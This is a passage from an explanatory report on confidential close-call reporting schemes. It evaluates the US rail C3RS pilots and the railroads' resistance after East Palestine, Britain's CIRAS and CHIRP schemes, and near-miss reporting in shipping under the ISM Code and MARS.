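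C3RS also does not serve whistleblowers, because NASA rejects reports of wilful violations. An employee who knew that managers were falsifying records, as at the Hamaoka nuclear plant, would have to report it elsewhere.

### Results at the four pilot sites

FRA started the first C3RS pilots between 2007 and 2011 in parts of two freight railroads (Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific) and two passenger railroads (New Jersey Transit and Amtrak). Ranney and colleagues followed each pilot for about five years, using interviews, staff surveys, close-call reports and the companies' accident records. They concealed which site was which, but Sites 1 and 4 were clearly the freight railroads, because both freight railroads eventually left the programme and both passenger railroads stayed.

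| Site | Change in derailments | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (freight) | −41%, counting only those caused by human error | +9% at a similar site of the same railroad |
| 2 (passenger) | −30% in months of active reporting, counting only those caused by damaged switches | No separate site |
| 3 (passenger) | −20%, not statistically significant | No separate site |
| 4 (freight) | −32% | −40% in areas without C3RS |

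At Site 4, derailments fell from 22 to 15 a year, but they fell even faster in parts of the railroad without C3RS, so Ranney and colleagues concluded that the programme had made no difference. There was no similar site to compare with Sites 2 and 3, so the declines there might also have happened without the programme.

The evidence from Site 2 is the stronger of the two because it includes a plausible mechanism. Crews at this railroad had secretly repaired damaged switches. Once C3RS protected them from discipline, they told their supervisors, and qualified staff made the repairs before another train arrived. In seven months when nobody reported a damaged switch to C3RS, derailments returned to about their earlier rate. After adjusting for snowier winters during the pilot, Ranney and colleagues estimated a reduction in derailments of close to 50 percent.

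Injuries at Site 2 also fell, from 9.3 to 7.6 a month, while the railroad was carrying out corrective actions that might prevent injuries. This work later slowed, partly because many members of the review team had left at the same time, and injuries rose again. But the evaluators chose the periods of high and low activity after talking to people at the site, so the pattern is less convincing than if they had defined the periods in advance.

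At Site 3, disciplinary hearings fell by 39 percent. Ranney and colleagues estimated that the railroad avoided 89 hearings and saved about $890,000. A promise not to punish people naturally leads to fewer hearings, so the drop is not evidence of greater safety.

### How much of the fall at Site 1 was real

Site 1 had the largest fall in derailments. Its rate of derailments caused by human error fell from 4.85 per 100,000 cars moved before corrective actions began to 2.87 afterwards. At its comparison site, the rate rose slightly, from 2.15 to 2.35.

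To estimate the effect of C3RS, assume that Site 1 would otherwise have changed in the same proportion as the comparison site:

- Site 1: 2.87 ÷ 4.85 = 0.59, a fall of 41 percent
- Comparison site: 2.35 ÷ 2.15 = 1.09, a rise of 9 percent
- Site 1 relative to the comparison site: 0.59 ÷ 1.09 = 0.54, a relative fall of about 46 percent

The weakness of this estimate is that Site 1 started with more than twice the derailment rate of the comparison site. As with the worst nuclear plants before 1979, part of that high rate may have reflected a bad spell that would have ended anyway, an effect known as regression to the mean. The comparison site's rate was much lower, so it had no similar bad spell to recover from. If Site 1's normal rate was 4.0 and a few bad years had pushed it up to 4.85, the programme would account only for the fall from 4.0 to 2.87, or 28 percent.

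The baseline covered three and a half years, so a run of pure bad luck is unlikely. But an inexperienced workforce or a poor local manager, for example, can cause a difficult period that lasts for years. A site with a high rate may also have more problems that are easy to fix. Its improvement would then be real, but a better-run site could not be expected to improve as much.

If derailments with other causes, such as broken track, fell just as much, something other than C3RS was probably responsible. Site 1's managers did not provide data on these derailments because they thought the programme could affect only human error.

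The site did make changes that could have prevented derailments. It put a camera in the yard, added reflective markers to make switch positions easier to see, and introduced a policy to make sure crews removed derails, which are devices designed to force a runaway car off the track. C3RS probably reduced derailments at Site 1, but the 46 percent figure likely overstates what another railroad could expect.

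### Site 4: more reports, less information

Site 4 received more than three times as many reports per eligible worker as any other site. Many of these reports contained little detail, and Ranney and colleagues concluded that some workers were reporting mainly to escape punishment. The review team could not determine the causes of events from such reports, and union members did not help carry out the few corrective actions that followed.

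Managers had meanwhile introduced a harsher disciplinary system. The railroad disciplined one worker for an offence connected with a C3RS report, and the worker lost six months of work. The share of surveyed workers willing to report fell from 82 to 62 percent during the pilot. Of those unwilling, 55 percent said that reporting was too much bother, 29 percent feared punishment and 23 percent thought nothing would change. At Sites 1 and 2, the share willing to report rose from about half to 83 percent.

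Workers' opinions of their supervisors improved at all four sites, including Site 4, where ratings of supervisors' fairness rose from 2.7 to 3.2 on a five-point scale. Workers may therefore get on better with their immediate boss without trusting the company to honour an agreement. The surveys were voluntary, so they may also have missed the most disaffected workers.

Site 4's managers tried to get fuller accounts by requiring every member of a crew to report if they wanted protection. The local union agreed but the national unions did not, and the railroad left. Site 1, which had the best measured results, withdrew later because it doubted that NASA's national database would conceal the identity of the railroad and its workers. Its departure is therefore not evidence that C3RS had failed to improve safety.

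Site 4's experience is also a reason not to judge C3RS by the number of reports. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *USDOT and FRA Continue Pressing on Rail Safety* (2024) counts nearly 31,000 reports since the programme began. This shows that workers use the system, but a railroad may learn nothing from a short report that only protects its author.

### Accident rates after the programme grew

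By January 2024, C3RS covered 27 railroads and more than 32,000 workers. FRA could by then compare participating railroads with the rest of the industry, but the results are less clear than they first appear.

Accidents per million train miles fell by about 20 percent at participating railroads after they joined C3RS, and by 3 percent at other railroads over the same period, according to a 2024 FRA analysis cited in CBS News' *Railroad companies fail to join safety program after toxic Ohio derailment*. Multer and colleagues, who also used FRA's accident data, found that participating railroads had lower accident rates in some cases, but not consistently over time. They warned that the comparison could not account for other safety measures that railroads had introduced independently.

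These findings are compatible, because an average improvement of 20 percent can include years in which participants did no better than other railroads. The more serious problem is that railroads chose whether to join. A company whose managers and unions can agree on C3RS may also be good at training staff or maintaining track. Most participants were also passenger or small freight railroads, whose work differs greatly from that of a company running long freight trains across half the country. The pandemic also complicates the comparison because many railroads joined in 2020, when traffic collapsed. The number of reports fell by 64 percent between 2019 and 2020.

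The gap of 17 percentage points is therefore consistent with a useful programme, but it does not show how much C3RS contributed.

### What railroads did with the reports

Multer and colleagues also classified 232 corrective actions that railroads had taken in response to reports:

| Type | Number | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative or organisational | 101 | 43.5% | New procedures, training, supervision |
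| Symbolic | 63 | 27.2% | Signs, job aids, written messages |
| Engineering | 36 | 15.5% | Safer equipment, sensors, physical barriers |
| Behavioural | 32 | 13.8% | Using the right tools, wearing protective equipment |

Written communications were the most common measure, accounting for 46 of the 232. Only five measures involved installing new equipment. Review teams can often send a notice or put up a sign without asking for money, whereas a costly change needs approval from senior managers, who may delay or refuse it. A sign can be a good remedy for a hidden speed restriction, but if the problem is a badly designed junction, workers may forget a written warning long before the railroad rebuilds the track.

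Almost none of the railroads formally tracked whether their corrective actions worked. The exception was Metro-North, a passenger railroad serving New York's suburbs, which had hired a full-time manager for C3RS. When the company already knew about an event, its review team invited the worker to a confidential interview conducted by union members. The manager said that a one-sentence report could now lead to a full risk analysis. Metro-North also let all its employees see the report data, which gave them some evidence that reporting was worthwhile.

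Another railroad used C3RS reports to design training in which staff act out a close call while colleagues watch. Other railroads have copied the idea with FRA's support. Peer-sharing bodies exist to encourage this kind of exchange, but until recently it happened mainly among C3RS participants. GAO's *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022) criticised FRA and NASA for doing little to share success stories with the rest of the industry.

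### The promise after East Palestine

GAO found that 23 of the country's nearly 800 railroads were taking part in the programme in August 2022, and that about 77 percent of eligible employees worked for railroads outside it. None of the largest freight companies, known as Class I railroads, were taking part.

In February 2023 a Norfolk Southern train derailed at East Palestine, Ohio. Thirty-five cars caught fire, toxic gas spread, and everyone within a mile had to leave their homes. On 27 February the transportation secretary, Pete Buttigieg, wrote to the Class I railroads asking them to join C3RS. According to Vantuono, in *AAR*, their trade association, the Association of American Railroads, replied three days later that all seven would join. A merger soon reduced the number of Class I railroads to six.

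The association also complained in its letter that reports lacked detail, took at least 30 days to arrive, and might not stay confidential. It wanted FRA to fix these problems and to let railroads deal with employees who repeatedly misused the system to avoid the consequences of unsafe behaviour.

Norfolk Southern acted first, agreeing in January 2024 to a one-year pilot for about 1,000 engineers, conductors and yard staff based in Atlanta; Elkhart, Indiana; and Roanoke, Virginia. A second agreement, which the Federal Railroad Administration (2024) published that August, covered its train dispatchers. BNSF, another Class I railroad, also began a partial trial. CBS News found that two and a half years after the derailment, no Class I railroad had fully joined.

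FRA had asked a working group of railroads, unions and federal officials to settle the remaining disagreements. In March 2025 FRA ended the group, telling its members by email that they had "reached an impasse".

### The dispute over repeat offenders

The railroads' most persistent objection is that C3RS could become a "get out of jail free card" for careless workers. They want a limit like the one in aviation. The railroads' association says an airline worker who reports the same violation twice within five years can face discipline (Fortune, 2024). Vince Verna of the Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen (BLET), the engineers' union, told CBS News that C3RS was "a don't-shoot-the-messenger program."

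Both sides have a point. A railroad should not have to ignore an engineer who repeatedly makes the same dangerous mistake, and the poor reports at Site 4 suggest that some workers use the system mainly for protection from punishment. But two reports of the same mistake may mean that a signal is hard to see. If the second report can lead to punishment, workers may not file it, and the railroad may never learn that its first remedy failed.

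A limit on the number of reports would also be hard to enforce without weakening confidentiality, because someone would have to record who had reported what. A possible compromise is to limit how often a worker can use NASA's receipt to stop a disciplinary case. The railroad already knows who the worker is in such cases, so it could count the cases without learning who wrote the other reports. Even this limit might discourage some workers from reporting, and the unions could reasonably ask for evidence that repeat offenders are common before accepting it.

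### Are the railroads' own systems good enough?

The Class I railroads also argue that they already have confidential hotlines, some with review teams much like those in C3RS, and that these get information to managers faster. C3RS's own evaluators, Multer and colleagues, lend the criticism some support, having found that slow processing and thin reports were serious weaknesses. NASA shortened some waiting times in 2024 but could not say how much difference this made.

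However, workers who use a company hotline have to trust the employer's promise of secrecy. Unions say their members avoid such hotlines for fear of retribution. BLET complained in early 2025 that the Class I railroads still favoured "harsh discipline" for workers who reported safety violations and injuries. The association's 2023 letter, as Vantuono quotes it, gives no results for the companies' own systems that could be compared with those of C3RS.

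The association pointed out that the Class I railroads' main-line accident rate had fallen by 49 percent since 2000. This shows that freight railroads can improve without C3RS. But the industry-wide rate of accidents caused by human error, the kind C3RS mainly addresses, rose by 13 percent in 2022.

Amtrak's experience suggests that strict discipline can discourage workers from sharing safety information. In 2016 one of its trains hit a backhoe near Chester, Pennsylvania, killing two workers. Amtrak unions had temporarily pulled out of C3RS during a contract dispute and in response to a new zero-tolerance policy on safety violations. Federal investigators found more than two dozen unsafe conditions, many involving rule violations, and thought a programme like C3RS could have prevented the crash. Nobody can know whether a worker would have reported the right problem in time, but workers who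 knew about the unsafe conditions had lost one safe way to report them.

It is less clear that C3RS would have prevented the East Palestine derailment. Reports from the pilot programs mostly concerned events that crews could observe, such as speeding and switching errors, and the system can do little about a fault that nobody notices.

The railroads' refusal differs from the free-rider problem in the example of the thirty companies. A railroad that joins C3RS keeps much of the benefit, because it has fewer derailments on its own tracks, and FRA pays for NASA's work. But it gives up some control over discipline and over information about its failures. Managers who doubt the benefit may think this is too much to give up, and staying out has brought them little trouble beyond criticism from politicians and unions.

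### A new trial, a new rule and a bill

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (July 2026) gives the first detailed account since the original pilots of how C3RS works at a large freight railroad. It does not name the company, but the three locations, the staff involved and the planned length of 12 months match Norfolk Southern's first agreement. The railroad later extended the pilot to about 18 months.

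The company's safety department organised meetings and worked with other departments on corrective actions. Each location had its own review team, whose members knew the local tracks well enough to make sense of vague reports. But the teams did not share much with one another. One team replaced outdated terminology at its own location and did not recommend a wider change, although it agreed that the same problem probably existed elsewhere.

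Many workers did not trust C3RS or knew little about it. The introduction to the programme took place over two days, between jobs, so anyone absent missed it. Review team members later set aside time to explain the programme to their colleagues in person.

The railroad had also dropped earlier safety initiatives after a year, and some team members thought workers expected it to drop this one too. The evaluation covered only the first nine months and did not measure accidents, so it cannot show whether C3RS makes a large freight railroad safer.

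FRA has made joining C3RS easier. Its regulations normally require a railroad to revoke an engineer's or conductor's certificate for certain violations, so each participating railroad had to apply for a waiver and keep renewing it. FRA's *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers and Conductors* (2026), a rule published in April, permanently exempts events from this requirement if workers report them properly through C3RS. Unions supported the aim but objected that FRA and a railroad could sign an agreement without them. FRA replied that some railroads have non-union employees, who should not lose the chance to take part.

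The rule leaves participation voluntary. Jared Cassity, safety director of the conductors' union SMART-TD, argued in *Class I railroads must join confidential close call reporting system* (2026) that the Class I railroads must take part. A new Railway Safety Act before Congress would require all Class I railroads and Amtrak to participate for two years. The Association of American Railroads (AAR) opposes the bill's mandates and says it would rather focus on innovation, according to *AAR Gives Railway Safety Act the Cold Shoulder*.

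A legal requirement would settle whether railroads join, but it could not make workers write honest, detailed reports. Two years may also be too short for workers to see that colleagues who report go unpunished and that the railroad fixes the problems they describe. FRA gave its original pilots five years, and at Site 4 workers were less willing to report at the end than at the beginning.

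## CIRAS and CHIRP: confidential reporting run by British non-profit bodies

After two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in west London in October 1999, killing 31 people, every main-line railway company in Britain had to join CIRAS, the Confidential Incident Reporting and Analysis Service. The bill before Congress would put a similar duty on the largest American freight railroads. CIRAS passes transport workers' safety concerns to the company responsible, and CHIRP, the Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme, does much the same for aviation and shipping. C3RS shields American railway workers from discipline, but the British schemes protect people who report only by keeping their identities secret.

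### How the schemes began

CIRAS dates from 1996, when ScotRail, which ran Scotland's passenger trains, invited a University of Strathclyde team to set up a reporting system, according to *Mitigating safety risk through confidential reporting* (Langer, Miles and Morris, 2017). The journalist Olga Wojtas explained that staff were reluctant to put safety problems on record because reporting was linked to disciplinary procedures.

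The researchers took a first account by form or telephone, followed it up with a telephone questionnaire, and interviewed some workers at length. Times Higher Education reported that they kept the database on a computer with no network connection and locked the data in a safe every night. They also replaced place names with a code, because on a quiet line the location could reveal who the driver was.

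More companies joined voluntarily, and CIRAS became national in 2000, after the Ladbroke Grove crash. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, supported the scheme but hoped that the industry's culture would eventually "make confidential reporting unnecessary", as quoted in CIRAS's *Representatives' Handbook* (2016). Instead, CIRAS has expanded to buses, trams, metros, highways and ports.

CHIRP started in aviation and took its present form in November 1996, according to CHIRP's *What we do*. Its aviation programme concentrates on British airspace, while its maritime programme accepts reports from anywhere. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency based its "Deadly Dozen", a list of human factors that cause accidents, on the maritime programme's findings from 2003 to 2013.

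### Who owns them and who pays

Only CHIRP is a registered charity. CIRAS is a not-for-profit company owned by the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), a railway industry body, although CIRAS's *About us* page describes it as financially and operationally independent of RSSB.

| | CIRAS | CHIRP |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Company limited by guarantee, a subsidiary of RSSB | Registered charity and company limited by guarantee |
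| Funding | Annual levy on about 2,000 member companies, in nine bands by turnover | Grants, about half from the aviation regulator and half from maritime organisations |
| Who can report | Staff of member companies, including about other companies | People working in aviation or at sea |
| Oversight | Advisory committee of members, unions and independent experts | Up to 12 trustees, one of whom the aviation regulator nominates |

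Charity status gives CHIRP some protection from the companies it questions. These companies own no part of it and pay no membership fee, and its trustees have a legal duty to pursue its stated purposes of collecting safety reports and giving advice based on them.

CHIRP's *Annual Report 2024/25* (2025) shows an income of £553,213, of which £279,508 came from the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the regulator and the only funder of the aviation programme. CHIRP gives the CAA only anonymised information and no access to its database. This protects reporters, but it would do little to protect CHIRP if the CAA disliked its criticism and cut the grant.

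The maritime programme's money comes from several sources, none supplying more than a quarter. The two largest funders are the ITF Seafarers' Trust and the Lloyd's Register Foundation, whose business arm inspects and certifies ships. Most of CHIRP's reserves are tied to one programme or the other. In March 2025 it had £20,614 that it could spend freely, enough to run the charity for about two weeks.

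CIRAS has the more obvious conflict of interest, because its members pay for a service that brings them complaints about themselves, but it has so many members that it could probably afford to lose one it had annoyed. Some members also have little choice about using such a service, because the rules of Sentinel, the scheme that controls who may work on the railway's tracks, require companies to give their workers access to confidential reporting. Most CIRAS members are suppliers, so the large membership partly reflects these rules and is weak evidence that companies are eager to hear complaints.

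### A railway worker's complaint

CIRAS's *Safety culture reviewed* describes a concern about Transport for Wales Rail. The reporter said the company welcomed safety concerns but often did not tell staff what had happened as a result. The reporter also thought the company did not regularly assess staff with safety responsibilities or always tell them about changes to working methods. Station staff did not have clear enough information about how to raise certain issues.

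Under CIRAS's usual procedure, such a complaint goes through six steps:

1. The worker contacts CIRAS by telephone, app, online form or post. Only a three-person team learns who the worker is.
2. One of the team discusses the concern by telephone and asks, among other things, whether the worker has already raised it with the employer.
3. The team writes a report without identifying details, naming a location only if enough people work there. If it cannot guarantee confidentiality, it does not send the report and tells the worker where else to go.
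4. The company investigates and replies. CIRAS does not investigate anything itself.
5. CIRAS gives the worker the reply. A worker who is still concerned can respond, and CIRAS carries messages between the two sides.
6. CIRAS closes the case and deletes the worker's details six months later. It publishes some cases openly and others only to members.

The reporter asked Transport for Wales Rail to give feedback to anyone who raised a health and safety concern. The company considered feedback, staff assessment and information in its investigation. A company can fairly easily change its feedback policy, but only its staff can tell whether their managers have started answering them. CIRAS has no inspectors, so it depends on the reporter to come back if nothing improves.

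### Cockroaches on a ship

CHIRP also removes identifying details, and approaches a company or authority only if the reporter agrees. Nearly 200 volunteer experts sit on its six advisory boards, where they review reports and suggest what to do. An exchange with a company can take several months. CHIRP publishes selected cases in its newsletters, with its own comments.

CHIRP's *Annual Digest of Reports and Insight Articles 2025-26* (2026) contains one of the fullest recent cases. A ship's crew reported cockroaches in their food, refrigerators and bedding. They said the captain had threatened them to keep them quiet, and that inspectors at two ports had not looked closely at conditions on board.

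CHIRP contacted the flag state (the country where the ship was registered), which contacted the company. The company arranged to fumigate the ship but did not follow its own safety procedures. Some of the crew were reportedly asleep in their cabins when the fumigation began. CHIRP obtained the safety data sheet for the chemical and found that inhaling it posed a high health risk. The company had also told the crew to fumigate again on the way to the next port, without proper masks. CHIRP took the case back to the flag state and stayed in touch with the crew.

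The report led the company to carry out the fumigation the crew needed, but in a way that could have poisoned them. CHIRP found out because the crew could send it further information, including video. If the report had been anonymous and CHIRP had had no way to contact the crew, it might have recorded the fumigation as a success.

An airline handled a different complaint better. Ground staff had tried to declare boarding complete while cabin crew were still dealing with passengers queuing between the aircraft door and the galley. After CHIRP raised the matter, the airline reminded staff of the standard procedures and changed its boarding policy to make misunderstandings less likely.

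### How many reports lead to action

| Scheme and period | Reports | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| CIRAS, 2008–12 | 2,228 | 45% led to improvements |
| CIRAS, 2023/24 | – | 73% led to action |
| CHIRP aviation, 2024/25 | 477 | CHIRP raised 69 with companies or authorities |
| CHIRP maritime, 2024/25 | 300 from individuals | CHIRP raised 73 with companies or authorities |
| CHIRP maritime, 2025 | 330 | Corrective action in "virtually every instance" |

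The earlier CIRAS figures come from the University of Strathclyde's *Improved railway safety through the implementation of a confidential incident reporting*. The university wrote it for a national assessment of its research, so it had reason to present its invention favourably. The later figures, from CIRAS's *What are people reporting 2023/24*, may use a different definition of success, so the rise from 45 to 73 percent does not prove that companies became more responsive. An "action" could also be anything from repairing a platform to reminding staff of a rule.

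CHIRP's maritime director, Adam Parnell, made the claim about "virtually every instance". It makes more sense as a claim about the cases CHIRP pursued than as a claim that nearly all 330 reports changed something. In the year to March 2025, CHIRP raised only about a quarter of its maritime reports, and about one in seven of its aviation reports, with anyone who could act on them. The remaining reports can still be useful for newsletters and for spotting trends.

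Maritime reports are increasing from a five-year average of 224. Companies also gave CHIRP 980 of their own internal reports in 2024/25, which makes the scheme more like a club whose members pool their experience. But reports from airline pilots fell from 98 to 52 in a year, and CHIRP does not know whether this is a good or bad sign. There may be fewer problems or better reporting within airlines, or pilots may not have heard of CHIRP or may have given up on it.

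### What people report

Train crews were the largest group of CIRAS reporters in 2025/26. CIRAS's *Periodic insights 25/26* lists rules and procedures as the leading theme. One example was a platform where staff dispatched the same type of train in several ways. Reporters blamed about 40 percent of problems on companies that failed to notice a hazard or fix a known one in time. The subjects of reports also change with the weather. In CIRAS's *Periodic reporting insights*, health and wellbeing became the top theme after bus drivers and others complained about the heat on board.

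Fatigue comes up persistently in all three industries. It accounted for 13 percent of CIRAS reports in the year before June 2016, and 22 percent of reports from the bus industry. Cabin crew, who sent 354 of CHIRP's 477 aviation reports in 2024/25, regularly complain about rosters and rest. CAA's *CHIRP Cabin Crew FEEDBACK Edition 90* (2026) notes that working hours within the legal limits can still leave crew physically and mentally drained.

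An airline can truthfully answer such a complaint by saying that its rosters are legal, but a scheme that receives the same complaint from several airlines can question the legal limits. CHIRP's reports contributed to the CAA's decision to review its rules on flying hours, which no single airline could have changed. CHIRP took a similar approach to superyachts, where crews kept reporting dangerous work at height. Most superyachts fly the flags of just seven states, and CHIRP persuaded flag states to raise the problem with captains and owners.

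### What differs from the American rail system

CIRAS and CHIRP offer no equivalent to the receipt that protects American railway workers who report through C3RS. If a British employer already knows about a driver's mistake, a confidential report will not prevent punishment. The British schemes are therefore more useful for complaining about working conditions than for admitting an error.

CHIRP's aviation reports fit this pattern. Airline pilots mostly wrote about company policies and their relations with management, while private pilots, who have no employer to discipline them, mostly wrote about individual errors. But only 21 reports came from private and recreational flying, and private pilots also have no managers to write about.

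The British schemes also have no equivalent of C3RS's joint review teams. The company investigates itself, sometimes under the managers who dismissed the worker's original complaint. CHIRP's volunteers can judge whether a company's answer makes technical sense, but they have no right to visit the workplace or see its records.

The lack of formal powers makes the British schemes easier to join. A company that joins CIRAS keeps its power to punish, unlike a railroad in C3RS, and gives up little beyond its levy and the time it spends answering letters. CHIRP can also take reports of deliberate wrongdoing, which C3RS rejects, and it escalated several allegations of criminal behaviour in 2025.

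CHIRP's influence depends largely on whether an authority will act on its information. In 2024/25 it raised safety concerns with 15 flag states, and 13 took some action. The crew whose ship had cockroaches had complained to their captain without success, and the company acted only after the flag state intervened.

### Companies that see no problem

In 2023/24, 69 percent of people who used CIRAS had first tried their employer's own channels. CIRAS's *Periodic insights 23/24* identifies dissatisfaction with employers' responses as the main reason for using the service. But in CIRAS's *Our members survey*, conducted in late 2025, 99 percent of the employees who handle CIRAS reports for member companies thought their company dealt well with concerns.

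The two groups are not directly comparable, because people who contact CIRAS are more likely than their colleagues to have had a bad experience. But a representative who is almost certain that the company handles concerns well may treat a CIRAS report as a misunderstanding to clear up. Still, 79 percent of the representatives said CIRAS helped bring out concerns their company might otherwise miss.

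If a company rejects a concern, CIRAS can go back to it with the worker's objections but cannot order it to act. One person who had reported a concern, quoted in CIRAS's *Frontline Matters*, was happy with CIRAS but "overall disappointed with my company's attitude."

Publicity might put more pressure on companies, but CIRAS uses it sparingly. In June 2026 it published *Fatigue concern for drivers and train crew operating out of Manchester Piccadilly* (2026), but only members can read more than the title. Passengers can therefore learn that someone was worried, but not what the company did about it. Members also asked in the survey for an annual summary of reports and data.

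### Small numbers and small crews

CHIRP's newsletter for cabin crew reaches about 23,800 people, and CHIRP receives roughly one report a year for every 67 of them. Other sectors send far fewer reports. In 2024/25 CHIRP received 19 from aircraft engineering, six from ground handling and security, and 12 from commercial fishing. Reports in such small numbers can reveal a hazard, but not how common it is or whether it is getting worse. CHIRP is also small enough for a minor fault to disrupt it. A software licensing problem stopped new reporters from using its website for a time, so it had to direct them to other ways of reporting.

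Confidentiality is hardest to maintain where people most need it. CIRAS can leave out the name of a small depot, but CHIRP could not ask a flag state to deal with cockroaches on a ship without identifying the ship. The captain would then know that the informant was one of a small crew. Reporting as a group makes it harder to single out one person, but a captain can punish the whole group.

In another case from CHIRP's 2025 digest, the owner and captain of a 24-metre vessel dismissed several crew members without notice after they complained repeatedly about their living conditions and safety. They got help only after an inspector from the seafarers' union federation intervened. They had complained openly, but even a confidential report might not have concealed their identities for long on such a small vessel.

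### Have the schemes prevented accidents?

Langer and colleagues, writing on CIRAS's behalf, acknowledge that it is difficult to say with any certainty how many accidents its reports have prevented, but maintain that there is clear evidence the scheme has made railways safer. Wilsdon and Muir (2005), in *CIRAS*, review the scheme's history and the problems that arose as it grew, but do not measure its effect on accidents. Much of the case for both schemes therefore rests on their own figures and on individual examples.

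A good independent study of CIRAS would be difficult because all the main-line railway companies had to join a confidential system at about the same time. As with INPO, there is no similar group of companies outside to compare them with. Bus companies joined later and at different times, so researchers could check whether injuries fell after each one joined. They would still need to allow for the possibility that safer companies joined sooner.

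In a six-month trial, CHIRP monitored the health and wellbeing of crews on six British-flagged ships, alongside their incident reports, to see whether it could identify the human causes of incidents in advance. Crews were able to send in reports in almost real time, but the trial included too few people to establish whether those with warning signs were more likely to have an accident.

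## Near-miss reporting in merchant shipping: the ISM Code and MARS

CHIRP received 300 maritime reports from individuals in 2024/25, although more than a million people work on merchant ships. Seafarers who report a near miss usually tell their own company. The International Safety Management (ISM) Code has required shipping companies to collect and analyse such reports since 1998, but it does not require them to share the lessons with other companies.

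### Thousands of owners and temporary crews

INPO's 22 members run similar plants under a single regulator. Merchant shipping has thousands of companies, and an owner can choose which country regulates a ship by registering it there. Many choose a "flag of convenience", a country that charges low taxes and may have little connection with the owner or the crew. These countries must enforce safety standards while competing for owners' business. This conflict may have made some of them more lenient, according to research cited in the *Study on the effectiveness and effective implementation of the ISM Code* (2024), which four experts wrote for the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping.

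Several companies may share responsibility for one ship. The owner often hires a management company, which may recruit the crew through agencies in several countries. The manager then holds the safety certificate, but the owner controls the budget, so a manager who learns of a worn part may not have the money to replace it.

Many seafarers work on contracts of a few months, so a manager who resents a report can hire someone else for the next contract instead of dismissing the person who wrote it. Seafarers also fear that recruitment agencies will blacklist them. The Maritime Labour Convention forbids agencies to keep blacklists, but a seafarer who gets no new offer after a contract ends cannot easily find out why.

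Shared fate is also weaker in shipping. A large oil spill can bring stricter rules for every tanker owner, but the loss of a bulk carrier in mid-ocean does other owners little harm, and one of them may get the cargo the lost ship would have carried next.

### The Herald of Free Enterprise and the ISM Code

On 6 March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck and the ship capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin, and the captain could not see them from the bridge. In October 1983 a sister ship had sailed from Dover with its doors open because the man responsible had fallen asleep. Captains had since asked for warning lights on the bridge, but the company's managers refused.

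*Hazard and Near-Miss Reporting* (Bhattacharya, 2019) traces the ISM Code to this disaster and others of the period, such as the Exxon Valdez oil spill, in which investigators found that organisational failures and human error were the main causes. IMO adopted the Code in 1993 and made it mandatory from 1998. Under the Code, each company writes its own safety procedures, and the country where its ships are registered, or an organisation acting for that country, audits the company and its ships.

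Section 9 of the ISM Code requires a company to have procedures to ensure that crews report accidents, hazardous situations and departures from the rules, and that the company investigates and analyses them. The company must also have procedures for corrective action, including measures to prevent a recurrence.

IMO later tried to make reporting less risky for crews. In *Reporting Near Misses* (2001), it invited governments to encourage reports "without fear of reprisal". Its 2008 guidance on near misses advises companies to build a "just culture", in which people can admit honest mistakes without punishment but remain answerable for unacceptable behaviour. It also advises companies to say in advance when they will guarantee confidentiality and freedom from punishment. The guidance is not binding, whereas an American railroad that joins C3RS signs an agreement not to punish.

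### Where the duty ends

If the Code had existed in 1983, a report about the sister ship's open doors should have gone through four steps:

1. The officer who found the doors open tells the captain, who reports it to the company.
2. The company investigates and finds that the bridge has no way of knowing whether the doors are shut.
3. It fits warning lights on all its ferries, or at least requires someone to confirm that the doors are closed before a ship sails.
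4. Auditors can later check that the company handled the report properly.

This might well have saved the Herald, which belonged to the same company. But a rival ferry company with the same weakness would have learned nothing, because the Code did not require anyone to tell it. After a similar event at a nuclear plant, INPO could issue a report with recommendations for every plant, and inspectors would check how the plants responded.

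Governments investigate the most serious accidents and send their findings to an IMO database, along with short summaries of the lessons. In IMO (2023), a working group noted that countries had recorded 121 very serious casualties since its previous review but had written fewer lessons than that, and the lessons varied in quality. A company's near misses, however, normally stay in its own files. IMO's 2024 study recommended publishing lessons in a form that companies could use for training, and possibly holding regular workshops where companies could compare practices.

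### MARS: a monthly page of other people's mistakes

The Mariners' Alerting and Reporting Scheme (MARS) offers seafarers a way around this limit. The Nautical Institute, a professional body for people who work in shipping, runs the confidential scheme. Anyone working at sea or in a related job can report an accident or near miss. Reports appear each month in the institute's journal, Seaways, and in a free, publicly searchable database. According to The Nautical Institute's *MARS*, the archive also includes condensed versions of official accident reports.

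An officer who knew about the open doors in 1983 could have reported them to a scheme like this. The editor would have removed the ship's and company's names and published an account of what went wrong, probably with advice never to assume that the doors are shut. A captain on a rival company's ferry could then have raised the matter at the next safety meeting.

Steamship Mutual's *Mariners Alerting & Reporting Scheme* listed issues up to number 405 by July 2026. At one issue a month, that is nearly 34 years of reports. Each issue usually contains several reports, so the archive probably holds a couple of thousand and is useful to a crew planning a dangerous job.

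MARS mainly publishes reports, whereas CHIRP can also take a complaint to a company or flag state. A MARS report is effective only if someone with the authority to make changes reads it. Shipowners' insurers provide part of the scheme's funding, including West P&I, which announced its sponsorship in 2011. They benefit because fewer accidents mean fewer claims.

### Accidents missing from the records

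Accidents are harder to hide than near misses, but many are still missing from the records. Psarros, Skjong and Eide (2010) compared two databases of tanker accidents between February 1997 and February 2007. The Norwegian Maritime Directorate's database held 2,209 records, and Lloyd's Register Fairplay, a commercial one, held 2,540. They estimated how many accidents each was missing by looking only at ships registered in Norway, which both should have covered.

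To illustrate such an estimate with invented numbers, suppose the government lists 100 accidents, the commercial database lists 80, and 32 appear on both lists. The commercial database therefore includes 32 percent of the accidents on the government's list. If it includes the same share of all accidents, there were 80 ÷ 0.32, or 250, in total, and the government recorded only 40 percent of them.

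Psarros and colleagues estimated that the Norwegian authority had recorded at most 41 percent of accidents and the commercial database at most 30 percent. These are upper limits because major accidents are likely to appear on both lists. The lists therefore overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimated total number of accidents too low and the percentages too high.

INTERTANKO's *Reporting of Accidents and Incidents* (2014), which the tanker owners' association and other industry bodies submitted to IMO, describes this study and a broader one by Hassel and colleagues (2011). Hassel and colleagues compared several countries' records with the commercial database for 2005 to 2009. The countries' best possible reporting rates ranged from 14 to 74 percent, and on average about half of all accidents went unreported.

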